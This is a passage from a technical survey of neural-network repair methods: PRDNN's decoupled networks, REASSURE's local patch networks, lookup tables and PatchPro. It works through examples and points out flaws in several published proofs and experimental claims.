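| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.733 | −0.8 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.6 | −0.467 | −0.5 |
| just above 1 | −1 | −0.467 | −0.467 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

A repair that keeps the boundaries fixed can still change outputs far from the repair points. Above x = 1, the original output was always −1, but the decoupled repair gives 0.533x − 1, which is about 52 at x = 100. PRDNN guarantees the smallest change to the weights of the chosen value layer, but even a small weight change can have a large effect on distant inputs' outputs.

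If the program has no solution, no edit to that value layer can meet the specification, though an edit to a different layer or an ordinary edit that moves a boundary might. In the previous section's three-point example, the program has no solution whichever layer PRDNN edits, because the inputs lie in one linear region and a value edit keeps the output linear there.

PRDNN has an advantage over APRNN with curved activation functions, which make APRNN's repairs so damaging. PRDNN's decoupled network uses the tangent line at each unit's existing position, so no unit has to move to a straight part of the curve first. So far the advantage is theoretical, because Tao and colleagues report that the PRDNN software supports only piecewise-linear functions.

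### Why the repaired function can jump

In the original network, the second unit switches on at x = 1, where its sum is 0. Its contribution therefore grows from 0, and the output bends there without jumping. In the repaired network, the activation channel still switches the unit on at x = 1, but the value channel's sum there is 2.133 − 1 = 1.133. The unit's contribution therefore jumps from 0 to 1.133, which raises the output from −1.6 to −0.467.

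To avoid the jump, the value sum must be 0 wherever the activation sum is 0. In the example, this means adding the condition r = −q to the program. The smallest repair then has q = 3.4 and r = −3.4, and the total change rises from 1.733 to 7.4. The condition is much more restrictive when there are many inputs, because a first-layer unit then switches along a flat surface. Its value sum is 0 everywhere on that surface only if its value weights and bias are a multiple of the original ones. This leaves each unit one number to adjust instead of one per input. An edit can also cause jumps in later layers, because it changes the values that reach them but not the points at which their units switch.

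Fu and Li count the loss of continuity as a defect of decoupling and make continuity a requirement for their own method. The loss matters less for a classifier, whose answer already changes abruptly at some inputs, than for a controller that uses the scores themselves. Such a controller could react sharply to a tiny change in a sensor reading. In the example, the output changes by more than 1 when the reading drifts past x = 1.

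A repaired network with a jump also cannot be converted back into an ordinary ReLU network that computes the same function, since ReLU networks compute only continuous functions. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest, as future work, converting the repaired network into a ReLU network that still meets the specification. The conversion would have to replace each jump with a steep slope. This problem does not arise with smooth activation functions such as tanh, because the tangent line changes gradually with the input.

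### Reducing polytopes to corners

Because a value edit leaves the linear regions in place, PRDNN can repair a polytope by repairing a finite list of points. It first cuts the polytope along the boundaries of the linear regions. The repaired network will be linear on each piece, whatever edit the solver chooses, so its output at any point in a piece is a weighted average of its outputs at the corners. If the set of allowed outputs is convex, it contains all such averages of its members, so correct outputs at the corners guarantee correct outputs everywhere in the piece. The converse also holds, since the corners belong to the piece. Therefore, if the point program has no solution, no edit to that value layer repairs the polytope.

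This requires a piecewise-linear activation function. The slope of tanh changes continuously with its input, so the input space can't be divided into regions where the network is linear.

Take the requirement that N stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The boundary at x = 1 cuts the interval in two. The corners are 0.5 and 1 for the left piece and 1 and 1.5 for the right piece. PRDNN counts x = 1 twice because the repaired function may have a different value on each side:

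- at 0.5: −0.8 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5p ≤ −0.4
- at 1, from the left: −0.8 ≤ −1 − p ≤ −0.4
- at 1, from the right: −0.8 ≤ −1 − p + q + r ≤ −0.4
- at 1.5: −0.8 ≤ −1 − 1.5p + 1.5q + r ≤ −0.4

Sotoudeh and Thakur leave q + r out of the third line in their worked example, although they explain in their appendix that each corner must use the on and off states of its own region. The omission does not affect the answer. The first line gives p ≥ −0.2 and the second gives p ≤ −0.2, so p = −0.2, and q and r can stay at 0. The repaired output falls from −0.4 at x = 0.5 to −0.8 at x = 1, then rises to −0.7 at x = 1.5.

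This repair has no jump at x = 1 because the second unit did not change. The first unit switches at x = 0, where its value sum is still 0. An ordinary network with 0.8 as the first unit's inner weight computes the same function, so here the second channel only helped with the calculation.

### The limit to lines and planes

PRDNN lists the corners with a tool that *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes in detail. The tool starts with a two-dimensional region as a single polygon and works through the network layer by layer. At each layer, it calculates every unit's sum at each polygon's corners. If a unit's sum is positive at some corners and negative at others, the unit switches somewhere inside, and the tool cuts the polygon along the line where the sum is 0. For example, if the sum is 2 at one corner and −1 at the next, the cut meets the edge between them two thirds of the way from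 the first corner to the second. Once no unit in the layer switches inside any polygon, the layer is linear on each of them, and the tool moves on to the next layer.

The number of polygons can grow exponentially in the worst case, though Sotoudeh and Thakur did not see this in practice. In more dimensions, the pieces are harder to cut and far more numerous. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite estimates that a network with m units has on the order of m^n linear regions in an n-dimensional input region. For the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network, m^n is 90,000 in two dimensions and about 2.4 trillion in five. PRDNN therefore repairs only polytopes that are lines or lie in a plane. The network's input space can still have any number of dimensions, since a line between two photographs is one-dimensional even though each photograph has thousands of pixels.

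Other algorithms can list linear regions in more dimensions. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) surveys several, including some that start in one region and repeatedly move to neighbouring ones. PRDNN could in principle use their output, but the linear program would still need constraints for every corner of every region.

### When the second channel is unnecessary

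Suppose the repair changes only the last layer, and no activation function follows that layer. The two channels are identical up to that point, so the last value layer receives the same numbers as the last layer of the original network, and there are no later units that could switch. One can therefore discard the second channel and put the new weights straight into the original network. The result is an ordinary direct weight edit, with the original architecture and no jumps.

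This is why Goldberger and colleagues could use a linear program to repair the output layer without decoupling, and why PRoViT could do the same for vision transformers. The second channel matters only for repairs to earlier layers. Even then, the two channels have the same values up to the edited layer, so an implementation can store just one extra layer, as Tao and colleagues point out.

Repairing an earlier layer is worth the effort if the last layer has too few weights to satisfy all the constraints, as can happen in a two-class network.

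### Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiments

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested PRDNN on a photograph classifier, a digit classifier and the collision-avoidance network N2,9. They mainly compared it with fine-tuning all layers, which was meant to run until every repair point was correct. They used two settings for each classifier and one for N2,9. They also tried a version of fine-tuning that changed one layer, penalised large changes and stopped early.

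The photograph classifier was SqueezeNet, with 727,626 parameters, limited to nine classes. It was 93.6% accurate on ordinary photographs but only 18.6% accurate on 752 unusual ones. PRDNN tried to repair each of ten layers. It found a repair that corrected all 752 photographs in seven layers, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on the tenth. Repairing the best layer lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning also corrected all 752 photographs, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by 15.4 points in one setting and 13.4 in the other. A gentler version of fine-tuning didn't lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it left accuracy on the unusual ones at about 19%.

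The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of method. In the worst layer, PRDNN lowered accuracy by 58.8 points, although its weight change was provably the smallest possible for that layer. Repairing layers near the output generally worked better. Sotoudeh and Thakur picked the best layer by measuring the loss on about 500 ordinary photographs and reported the result on the same photographs, which slightly favours PRDNN. Repairing that layer took eight and a half minutes, but trying all ten layers one after another took over four hours. Fine-tuning took about an hour and twenty minutes in one setting and two and a half hours in the other.

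Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired the digit classifier along 100 lines. Each line runs from a clean image to a foggy version of the same image, and every image along it has to receive the correct label. The lines crossed enough linear regions to produce 16,024 corners.

| Method, 100 lines | Accuracy lost on clean digits (points) | Accuracy gained on other foggy digits (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
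| PRDNN, middle layer | 2.4 | 42.9 | 10 min 56 s |
| PRDNN, last layer | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 3.2 | 60.0 | 2 s |

With the better learning rate, fine-tuning improved accuracy on foggy digits much more than PRDNN, and its loss on clean digits was between those of the two PRDNN repairs. PRDNN's main advantage in this experiment was its guarantee for every image on the 100 lines, which fine-tuning on a sample of images cannot give. PRDNN also has no learning rate to choose, whereas fine-tuning with the higher rate and 50 lines did not converge and left the classifier at about the level of guessing.

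The collision-avoidance experiment required two simplifications. Property φ8 applies to a five-dimensional region, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices that contained violations. The property also allows either of two advisories, "clear of conflict" or "weak left", but a linear program cannot express an either-or constraint. At each corner, they therefore required whichever advisory had the better score in the original network.

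Taken literally, that rule can miss a forbidden advisory between two corners of the same piece if the corners get different advisories. The network chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Suppose the scores for "clear of conflict", "weak left" and a forbidden advisory are 0, 10 and 1 at one corner and 10, 0 and 1 at another. Both corners are correct, but halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 1, so the network chooses the forbidden advisory. Requiring the same advisory at all corners of a piece would prevent this.

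PRDNN found a repair for all ten slices in 21 seconds, but only in the last layer. For every earlier layer, it proved that no value edit could satisfy the constraints. The last layer of N2,9 has no ReLU after it, so the successful repair was an ordinary weight edit that did not need the second channel. The repaired network gave correct advice on all 5,466 test points that had been correct before, whereas fine-tuning had made 650 of them incorrect. Of 5,466 further counterexamples, the repair corrected 5,176. The other 290 still violate φ8, so the property does not hold over its full five-dimensional region.

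Sotoudeh and Thakur contrast their repair, which covered more than 150,000 corners in 21 seconds, with that of Goldberger and colleagues, which fixed a few points after days of computing. Both teams edited only the output layer, so decoupling cannot explain the difference in speed.

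## Adding a patch network that is active only in the faulty region

REASSURE, the method of Fu and Li, leaves the original network unchanged and adds the output of a patch network to its output. It calculates the patch network's weights instead of training them. The patch equals a chosen correction on the faulty linear region, fades to zero just outside it, and is zero everywhere else. Because the patch consists of ReLU units, the repaired network is still a ReLU network, and its output is continuous.

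In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) rule out decoupled networks for robot control because of the jumps in their output, but call patches on the output a very promising direction.

### Finding the region and the smallest correction

Fu and Li explain the method with a network that has two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

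For all inputs between 0 and 1, the output must lie between 0 and 2. At (0.9, 0.9) the two hidden sums are 1.7 and 0.9, so both units are on and the output is 2.6, which is too high.

The first step is to find the linear region that contains the faulty input. Inside the region, each hidden unit's sum is a linear function of the input, so the sum's value and gradient at the faulty input determine that function. Each unit contributes one inequality, which requires its sum to be at least 0 if the unit is on and at most 0 if it is off. Training software already computes these gradients, so this step needs no search. In the example, the inequalities are x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1 and 2x₁ ≥ x₂, and the specification adds x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1. Together they define a four-sided region where f = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. In the rest of the square, the output already lies between 0 and 2, so this is the only faulty region.

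The second step is to choose a correction p, a linear function of the input plus a constant, by solving a linear program. The program minimizes the largest absolute value of p on the region while requiring f + p to stay in the allowed range throughout. At the corner (1, 1) the original output is 3, so this largest value must be at least 1.

Fu and Li print the solution p = −x₁/2 − x₂/2, which is wrong because it lowers the output at the corner (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3. The correction p = 0.5 − x₁/2 − x₂ is just as small and satisfies the specification.

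| Corner | Original output | With the printed patch | With 0.5 − x₁/2 − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With the second patch, the output on the region is 2.5x₁ − 0.5. Since x₁ runs from 0.2 to 1 there, the output runs from 0 to 2. The slip affects only the illustration, because the linear program includes the lower limit.

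As in PRDNN, checking the corners is enough, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) makes this objection to REASSURE, and to PRDNN and APRNN as well. For REASSURE it isn't quite fair, because Fu and Li also give a version of the program that uses only the region's faces. It relies on linear programming duality: if a linear function is never negative on a polytope, one can always write it as a sum of the polytope's inequalities, each multiplied by a number of at least 0, plus a constant of at least 0. In the example,

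2.5x₁ − 0.5 = 0.5 · (x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + 1 · (2x₁ − x₂).

Neither bracket is negative on the region, so the output cannot fall below 0. The upper limit works the same way, since 2 − (2.5x₁ − 0.5) = 2.5 · (1 − x₁). The program solves for the multipliers together with the patch. It needs one multiplier per face for each limit on the output. A region of image-sized inputs has far fewer faces than corners.

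The patch is the smallest only in the sense that it minimizes the largest change anywhere on the region. At (0.7, 0.7) the original output was 1.8, which is allowed, but the patch lowers it to 1.25. One extra unit could have enforced the upper limit without changing any correct output, by replacing the output y with 2 − ReLU(2 − y), which lowers everything above 2 to 2 and leaves the rest alone. REASSURE cannot produce this repair because p has to be linear on the region, and this repair bends in the middle of it. Majd and colleagues saw a similar problem when they applied REASSURE to a network that sets the angle of a prosthetic ankle. The controller obeyed the constraints in the repaired regions but performed worse there.

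### Confining the correction to the region

Left alone, p would apply to every input. To confine it, Fu and Li build a support network from a small ramp function,

r(z) = ReLU(γz + 1) − ReLU(γz),

which is 1 when z is at least 0, falls in a straight line as z becomes negative, and is 0 from z = −1/γ downwards. The number γ sets the steepness. Each face of the region gets one ramp, with z measuring how far the input is on the inner side of that face. For a region with m faces, the support network is

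g(x) = ReLU(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m − m + 1).

Inside the region, all m ramps equal 1, so g is 1. If the input is beyond any face by 1/γ or more, that face's ramp is 0 and the others add up to at most m − 1, so g is 0.

The obvious next move is to multiply p by g, but a ReLU network cannot multiply two of its own signals exactly. Fu and Li use subtraction instead:

h(x) = ReLU(p − K(1 − g)) − ReLU(−p − K(1 − g)).

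K is a constant at least as large as the maximum of |p| over all inputs. When g is 1, the formula reduces to ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), which is p. When g is 0, the input to each ReLU is at most 0, so h is 0. When g is between 0 and 1, h is p moved toward 0 by K(1 − g), stopping if it reaches 0.

For the example, K can be 1. The table shows points along the top edge of the square, where x₂ = 1, with γ = 10. The faulty region covers x₁ from 0.5 upwards.

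| x₁ | Support g | Correction p | Patch h | Original output | Repaired output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.49 | 0.8 | −0.745 | −0.545 | 1.49 | 0.945 |
| 0.48 | 0.6 | −0.74 | −0.34 | 1.48 | 1.14 |
| 0.46 | 0.2 | −0.73 | 0 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The patch has no effect by x₁ = 0.46. A larger γ would make the strip narrower but also steeper. Just outside the region, the original output changes by 1 per unit of x₁, whereas the repaired output changes by about 20 per unit in the opposite direction. Very steep slopes also cause numerical problems for verifiers.

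This steepness makes patches a bad fit for global robustness, which requires any two nearby inputs, wherever they are, to produce similar outputs. Fu, Wang and colleagues state in *REGLO* that earlier repair methods, including REASSURE, cannot handle this requirement. REASSURE's specifications concern one input at a time, whereas global robustness compares two, and a steep strip is itself a place where nearby inputs get very different outputs. In *Neural network editing*, a doctoral thesis that covers both methods, Fu (2024) describes an alternative that returns to editing weights. It finds the linear regions with large gradients and computes the smallest weight change that repairs them.

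### Stitching patches for neighbouring regions

A network often has many faulty regions, and each gets its own correction. If the regions are far apart, one can add the patches. But neighbouring regions share a face where both support networks equal 1, so a plain sum would apply both corrections there.

Fu and Li avoid this by stacking the patches. For two regions A₁ and A₂ with corrections p₁ and p₂, they first apply p₁ to both regions, using the larger of the two support values. Then they add the difference p₂ − p₁ to A₂ alone. An input in A₁ away from the shared face receives p₁, and an input in A₂ receives p₁ + (p₂ − p₁), which is p₂. With more regions, each further step l adds p_l − p_(l−1) to region l and every later region in the list. An input whose last region in the list is number l therefore receives p_l, because the earlier corrections cancel. The stacked patch is still a ReLU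 network, because ReLU units can compute the larger of two values as max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

The order of the list affects the result near shared faces. The strip around A₂ extends slightly into A₁, so inputs there receive a correction between the two. Whether the outputs for those inputs are still correct depends on how the patch changes from one correction to the other.

### What the theorems promise

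Fu and Li prove five results about the method, all of which come with conditions.

The repaired network satisfies the specification if REASSURE has a list of all the linear regions that violate it and γ is large enough. A verifier that returns one counterexample at a time does not produce this list, so another tool has to enumerate the linear regions. Fu and Li did this for the three-input HCAS network, but Majd and colleagues doubt that the approach will scale to high-dimensional inputs because it requires partitioning the input space. Their doubt applies to region repair, because point repair needs only the regions that contain the given points. REASSURE computes each of those directly, although the linear program for each one still grows with the number of inputs.

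The completeness result guarantees that the linear program has a solution. Because f is linear on the region, p can cancel it and replace it with any constant allowed output. A constant output is a poor repair, but it shows that a repair exists, and the program then finds the smallest one. PRDNN and APRNN have no such guarantee and sometimes report failure. The argument assumes that one set of allowed outputs applies to the whole region. Tao and colleagues' three-point example breaks this assumption because it sets three different limits within one linear region. Giving each input its own small box and patch could still repair it.

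According to the minimality result, once γ is large enough, the patch's largest change is the smallest possible among continuous piecewise-linear repairs that are linear on the faulty region. This comparison excludes repairs that are not linear there, such as the one-unit clip above.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the network and the number of faulty regions. The number of faulty regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the result does not contradict the hardness of verification.

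The last result limits side effects, and it is the main reason to prefer a patch to a weight edit. For every γ above some threshold, the function stays exactly the same on linear regions that do not touch the repaired one, and neighbouring regions that were correct remain correct. The first guarantee holds because a network has finitely many linear regions. On a bounded input space, each region that does not touch the faulty one is some positive distance away, so a narrow enough strip misses them all. The threshold depends on the smallest of those distances, but Fu and Li leave a lower bound on γ to future work, so a user has to pick a large γ and check the result.

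### Do correct neighbours stay correct?

The second half of the side-effect result is true for a network with one output. In the strip, the patch moves from p to 0 and stays between them. The allowed outputs form an interval, so if the original and corrected outputs are both allowed at the edge, every output between them is allowed too. Just outside the edge, f and p differ slightly from their values at the edge, but with a large γ the patch shrinks faster than they can change.

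The argument fails when there are several outputs. The formula for h shrinks each output coordinate by the same amount, K(1 − g), and coordinates that reach zero stay there while the others keep shrinking. The patch therefore does not follow a straight line from p to zero, so it can leave the allowed set even if that set is convex.

Suppose the rule is y₁ + 3y₂ ≤ 0 and, at some point on the edge, f = (0, 0) and p = (3, −1). The original output f gives 0 and the corrected output f + p gives 3 − 3 = 0, so the rule allows both. But when K(1 − g) reaches 1, the patch is (2, 0), so y₁ + 3y₂ = 2, which breaks the rule.

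These numbers can come from an actual repair. Take a network with one input between −1 and 1 and the two outputs (12 · ReLU(x), 0). For negative x the output is (0, 0), which obeys the rule. For positive x it is (12x, 0), which breaks it. At x = 1 the sum has to fall by 12. Lowering both outputs by m reduces the sum by 4m, so the largest change must be at least 3. The correction

p = (3 − 6x, −1 − 2x)

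achieves exactly that: none of its values on the faulty region exceeds 3 in size, and the corrected sum is 0 throughout. It is therefore an optimal solution of the linear program. Just to the left of x = 0, p is still close to (3, −1), and part of the way through the strip the output is close to (2, 0). With K = 9 and γ = 1,000, this happens at x = −1/9,000. Raising γ moves the faulty point closer to 0 but never removes it. The repair has broken a neighbouring region that was correct.

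Some of the program's other optimal solutions are harmless. For example, the correction (−3x, −3x) also has a largest value of 3, but it is 0 at the edge, so nothing has to fade. Which solution a user gets depends on the solver. The theorem covers any solution the program returns, so one bad optimum refutes it as stated. Two cases in the proof conclude that the whole patch is zero, which follows only if there is a single output.

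The soundness result has the same weakness when there are several faulty regions. Fu and Li derive it from the side-effect result, arguing that repairing one region never spoils another. Where two repaired regions meet, a strip of one lies in the fading zone of the other, and the output there can break the rule.

Stacked patches can fail even with a single output if the steps use different values of K. Suppose outputs must lie between 0 and 1 for x from 0 to 4. The original output falls from 2 at x = 0 to −1 at x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2 and stays at 1. The first two stretches are faulty, and their smallest corrections include 2x − 1 for the first and 2 − x for the second. Stacking applies 2x − 1 to both stretches and then adds 3 − 3x to the second. Just above x = 2, the first term is about 3 and the second about −3, so they should cancel as they fade. But if each step uses the smallest K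 that covers its own correction over all inputs, K is 7 for the first step and 9 for the second. A third of the way through the strip where the terms fade, the first has shrunk by 7/3 to about 0.67, while the second has shrunk by 3 to about 0. The output there is about 1.67 instead of the original network's correct 1. Using K = 9 for both steps fixes this example, as does listing the regions in the opposite order.

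There seems to be no published correction to the proof. Fu's thesis describes the method in nearly the same words as the original paper, as a localised change that provably corrects the faulty input. These counterexamples don't contradict that description, because they all concern inputs next to the repaired regions.

### Why "this class scores highest" is safer

The problem does not arise for most classifier specifications, which require one class k to score at least as high as every other class j. Let D be class k's score minus class j's in the original network at a point on the edge. If the neighbouring region was correct, D is at least 0. The correction adds p_k to class k's score and p_j to class j's, and the repaired region is correct, so D + p_k − p_j is also at least 0.

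In the strip, both corrections shrink towards zero by the same amount, which never reverses their order or increases the distance between them. If p_k is at least p_j, this is still true after shrinking, so class k's lead is at least D. If p_k is smaller, the disadvantage after shrinking is at most p_j − p_k, which is no more than D. Class k therefore stays ahead or level in both cases.

For example, let the scores of k and j be 5 and 2, with corrections −1 and 2, so that both corrected scores are 4. Halfway through the fading, when the reduction is 1, the corrections are 0 and 1 and the scores are 5 and 3. The argument depends on K being the same for every output, as Fu and Li define it. With separate constants, one correction could fade before the other and reverse the order of the scores.

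This reasoning compares scores at a single point on the edge, but the inputs in the strip are slightly further out. Suppose the corrections for k and j are 1 and 2 and k's original lead over j is exactly 1, so the corrected scores tie. While both corrections are still positive, they shrink by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 1. If k's original lead drops to 0.999 in that part of the strip, class j wins by 0.001. To prevent this, the linear program can require class k to lead by a small fixed margin throughout the faulty region, with γ large enough to keep the changes within the strip below that margin.

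Limits on individual outputs are also safe for a single patch, because each coordinate behaves like a network with one output. The risk is greatest for rules that combine several outputs with unequal coefficients, such as y₁ + 3y₂ ≤ 0. Fu and Li's HCAS specification requires the advisory "strong right", so it is one of the safer rules, and their experiments would probably not reveal the flaw.

### Patches that start from a hidden layer

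In a large network with many inputs, a linear region can have a huge number of faces, which makes the linear program slow and the patch large. Fu and Li therefore also let the patch start from a hidden layer. They split the network in two, treat the first part's outputs as the second part's inputs, and repair the second part the same way as before. Only the units after the split contribute inequalities, so the region is simpler to describe. The first part can be any kind of network, because the method never describes its linear regions.

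The patch is then local in the space of hidden values, which is weaker than being local in the space of inputs. Two inputs that produce the same hidden values receive the same correction, however different they are. The example network is an extreme case because, after its hidden layer, it only adds the two hidden values v₁ and v₂, with no further ReLU. The second part is therefore one linear region, with no boundary where a patch could fall to zero. If the program has to cover all hidden values from 0 to 2, one smallest correction is −(v₁ + v₂)/2, which halves the output for every input in the square. At (0, 0.9), far from the faulty region, the output drops from 0.8 to 0.4.

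In deeper networks, some ReLU units remain after the split and prevent the patch from affecting most inputs. The position of the split determines how many inputs share a region, and therefore the balance between locality and generalisation. A later split makes the calculation easier and extends the correction to more inputs that resemble the faulty one. This helps if the network got those inputs wrong in the same way, but does damage if it got them right.

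*PRUNE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the hidden-layer patch for nearly the opposite purpose, to make a classifier "forget" a training example whose owner has withdrawn it. An example counts as forgotten once the classifier gets it wrong. The patch attaches to the fully connected layers after the feature extractor. It uses Fu and Li's support network, and a linear program finds the smallest correction that makes a randomly chosen wrong class score highest.

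Li and colleagues claim in their main theorem that every other training example keeps its original output. This cannot hold in general, because the linear program imposes the wrong class on the entire linear region, including any other training example in it. The theorem needs the further condition that the region and its strip contain no other training example. A feature extractor makes this condition harder to meet, since it tends to give similar images similar hidden values. Li and colleagues even rely on the patch affecting similar examples when they have to remove many examples or a whole class. They patch a small representative set and expect the network to forget the others too. The original weights also remain in the network, so anyone who holds a copy can remove the patch and recover the old answers.

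## Switching patches on with a test outside the network

REASSURE builds its gate from ReLU units, so it needs a strip around each region and the constants γ and K. Ordinary program code can instead test whether an input lies in a region and add a correction only if it does. The output then equals the original network's output everywhere outside the region, but it usually jumps at the edge.

### Lookup tables

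The simplest design is a lookup table that stores an answer for each corrected input. Tao and colleagues used a hash table, which finds an entry without searching through the others. Storing 100 images of foggy digits took less than a second. The table matches only exact inputs, so changing one pixel of a stored image by the smallest possible step makes the lookup fail.

To cover whole regions, Tao and colleagues replaced the equality test with a membership test. A polytope contains an input if the input is a weighted average of the polytope's corners, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For example, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains (0.2, 0.3), with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. It does not contain (0.7, 0.6), which would need a weight of −0.3 on (0, 0). A linear-programming solver searches for the weights.

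They tried this on five polytopes. The seven corners of each polytope were copies of a misclassified foggy "8", rotated to seven angles between −30 and 30 degrees. The lookup returned "8" for every image inside a polytope but did not help with the same digits at other angles. A digit rotated by 5 degrees is generally not a pixel-by-pixel average of the seven copies, so it lies outside the polytope.

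### One patch for each ball

PatchPro, the method in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, keeps the membership test but replaces the stored answer with a small trained network. It mainly repairs local robustness, which requires a classifier to give the same answer for a clean image and for every image in a ball around it. The ball contains all images in which every pixel is within a radius r of its value in the clean image. The ball is shaped like a box, so the membership test only has to compare each pixel with two limits.

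The repair starts from clean images for which an attack has found a misclassified image in the ball. Each ball i gets its own patch P_i, and for an input x inside at least one ball the repaired network computes

F(x) = N(x) + the sum of P_i(x) over all balls that contain x.

PatchPro trains the patches with DeepPoly, a verifier that bounds each unit's value between two linear functions. For each wrong class, the gap is that class's score minus the right class's score. DeepPoly finds a linear function of the input that is at least as large as the gap everywhere in the ball. This function's maximum over the ball is easy to calculate by setting each pixel to the upper end of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the lower end if it is negative. The training loss adds up these maxima over the wrong classes, counting negative ones as 0. Gradient descent reduces the loss by changing only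 the patch's weights. A loss of 0 proves that no wrong class can outscore the right one anywhere in the ball.

A patch can also be correct before DeepPoly is able to prove it. Suppose the image is a single pixel x, the ball runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and there is one wrong class, with the gap

−5x + 2.4 − 10 · ReLU(x − 0.5).

Suppose also that the current patch adds 10x − 5 to the gap.

| x | Original gap | Change from the patch | Repaired gap |
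|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | −1.6 | 1 | −0.6 |

The repaired gap never rises above −0.1, so the patch works. But the ReLU unit is on in only part of the ball, so DeepPoly has to replace it with a linear lower bound, either 0 or x − 0.5. Neither choice proves the property. With 0, the upper bound on the gap is 5x − 2.6, which reaches 0.4 at x = 0.6. With x − 0.5, it is −5x + 2.4, which reaches 0.4 at x = 0.4.

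PatchPro therefore cuts the ball in half and bounds each half separately. The unit is off below 0.5 and on above it, so both bounds become exact and their maximum is −0.1. In an image with many pixels, PatchPro cuts along the pixel with the largest product of loss slope and range width. It does this for up to 25 rounds, cutting up to 800 of the pieces with the highest loss in each. The same patch has to work on all the pieces. If some are still unproved at the end, PatchPro returns the network without a guarantee.

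A cruder patch that lowers the gap by 2 everywhere would have passed immediately, because its upper bound is negative with either choice, without any cutting. The same approach works for any ball, because the original scores are bounded there and adding a large enough constant to the right class's score always satisfies the property. Inside its ball, a correct patch therefore gives the same classifications as a lookup that returns one stored answer for the whole ball.

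The proof covers the original network plus one patch, but two patches are active where two balls overlap. If the original gap is −5 and each patch raises it by 4, one patch brings it to −1 but both bring it to 3. Such overlaps should be rare, because the balls' clean images must differ by at most 2r in every pixel. Using only the first matching patch would avoid the problem.

The same training also works for other properties. PatchPro repaired property φ2 in 35 ACAS Xu networks, using one patch per network.

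### Where the proof is lost

DeepPoly's bounds become looser with every layer, and on large image classifiers they are too loose and too slow to compute. For these networks, PatchPro attaches the patch to a hidden layer near the output, so DeepPoly has to analyse only the last few layers. This analysis requires the range of each hidden value over the ball. PatchPro estimates each range from samples, by running two standard attacks inside the ball and taking the lowest and highest values they produce.

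Another image in the ball could produce a hidden value outside the sampled range, and the bound would not cover that image. The paper acknowledges that these repairs have no provable guarantee. Its abstract claims that 100% of repairs are provable on several high-dimensional datasets, but among the image classifiers this can be true only of the small digit networks.

The training loss also changes for large networks. It now counts negative maxima in full, so training keeps pushing the bounds down after they pass 0. For a patch with a single linear layer, this loss has no minimum, because raising the constant for the right class always lowers the loss further. The printed algorithm uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 10. With ten classes, one step would increase the right class's lead by 100 through the constants alone, far more than the usual differences between a classifier's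 scores. If the software follows the printed algorithm, each patch is essentially a strong push towards one class.

One experiment fits this explanation. When a single patch served all the balls, it corrected only 8% to 18% of the adversarial images, roughly the share expected from always favouring one of ten classes. Larger patches, with three hidden layers of 200 units, did no better than single-layer ones and sometimes worse. The paper suggests that the extra layers make the bounds looser.

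### Assigning patches to new images

Most images a classifier receives lie outside all the stored balls. For a new image, PatchPro uses the original network's prediction to switch on every patch whose stored clean image has the same predicted class. With 1,000 balls and ten classes, that is about 100 patches at once. PatchPro then uses the same patches for every image in the ball around the new image.

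In the experiments, the clean image therefore determines which patches are on before the attack begins. Suppose the original network correctly classifies a clean photograph as a cat, so the cat patches are on. An attacker then alters the photograph until the original network alone would classify it as a dog. The cat patches are still on, and their effect is strong enough to keep the answer at "cat".

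The paper reports how often the repaired network withstood AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on test images not used in the repair. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the rate was 93.4% for VGG19 and 88.3% for ResNet18, for both radii and any number of balls from 50 to 1,000. These rates are exactly the two networks' accuracies on unaltered images. The rates for the two networks tested on Tiny ImageNet, 64.4% and 68.2%, also equal their accuracies on unaltered images.

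A program without any patches could achieve the same rates by storing the original network's answer for each clean image and repeating it for every altered version. It would be right whenever the original network was right about the clean image, so the reported rates measure clean accuracy, not resistance to attack. The printed formula for the defence rate, however, compares the repaired network's answers with the original predictions instead of the true labels. The storing program would score 100% by that formula, so the experiments presumably used the true labels.

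In practice, a classifier under attack usually receives only the altered image. The original network would classify it as a dog, and PatchPro would switch on the dog patches, which reinforce the mistake. The paper lists wrong assignments for misclassified inputs as a limitation. It suggests using a separate method to detect adversarial images and recover their correct class, but a method that could do this would make the patches largely unnecessary.

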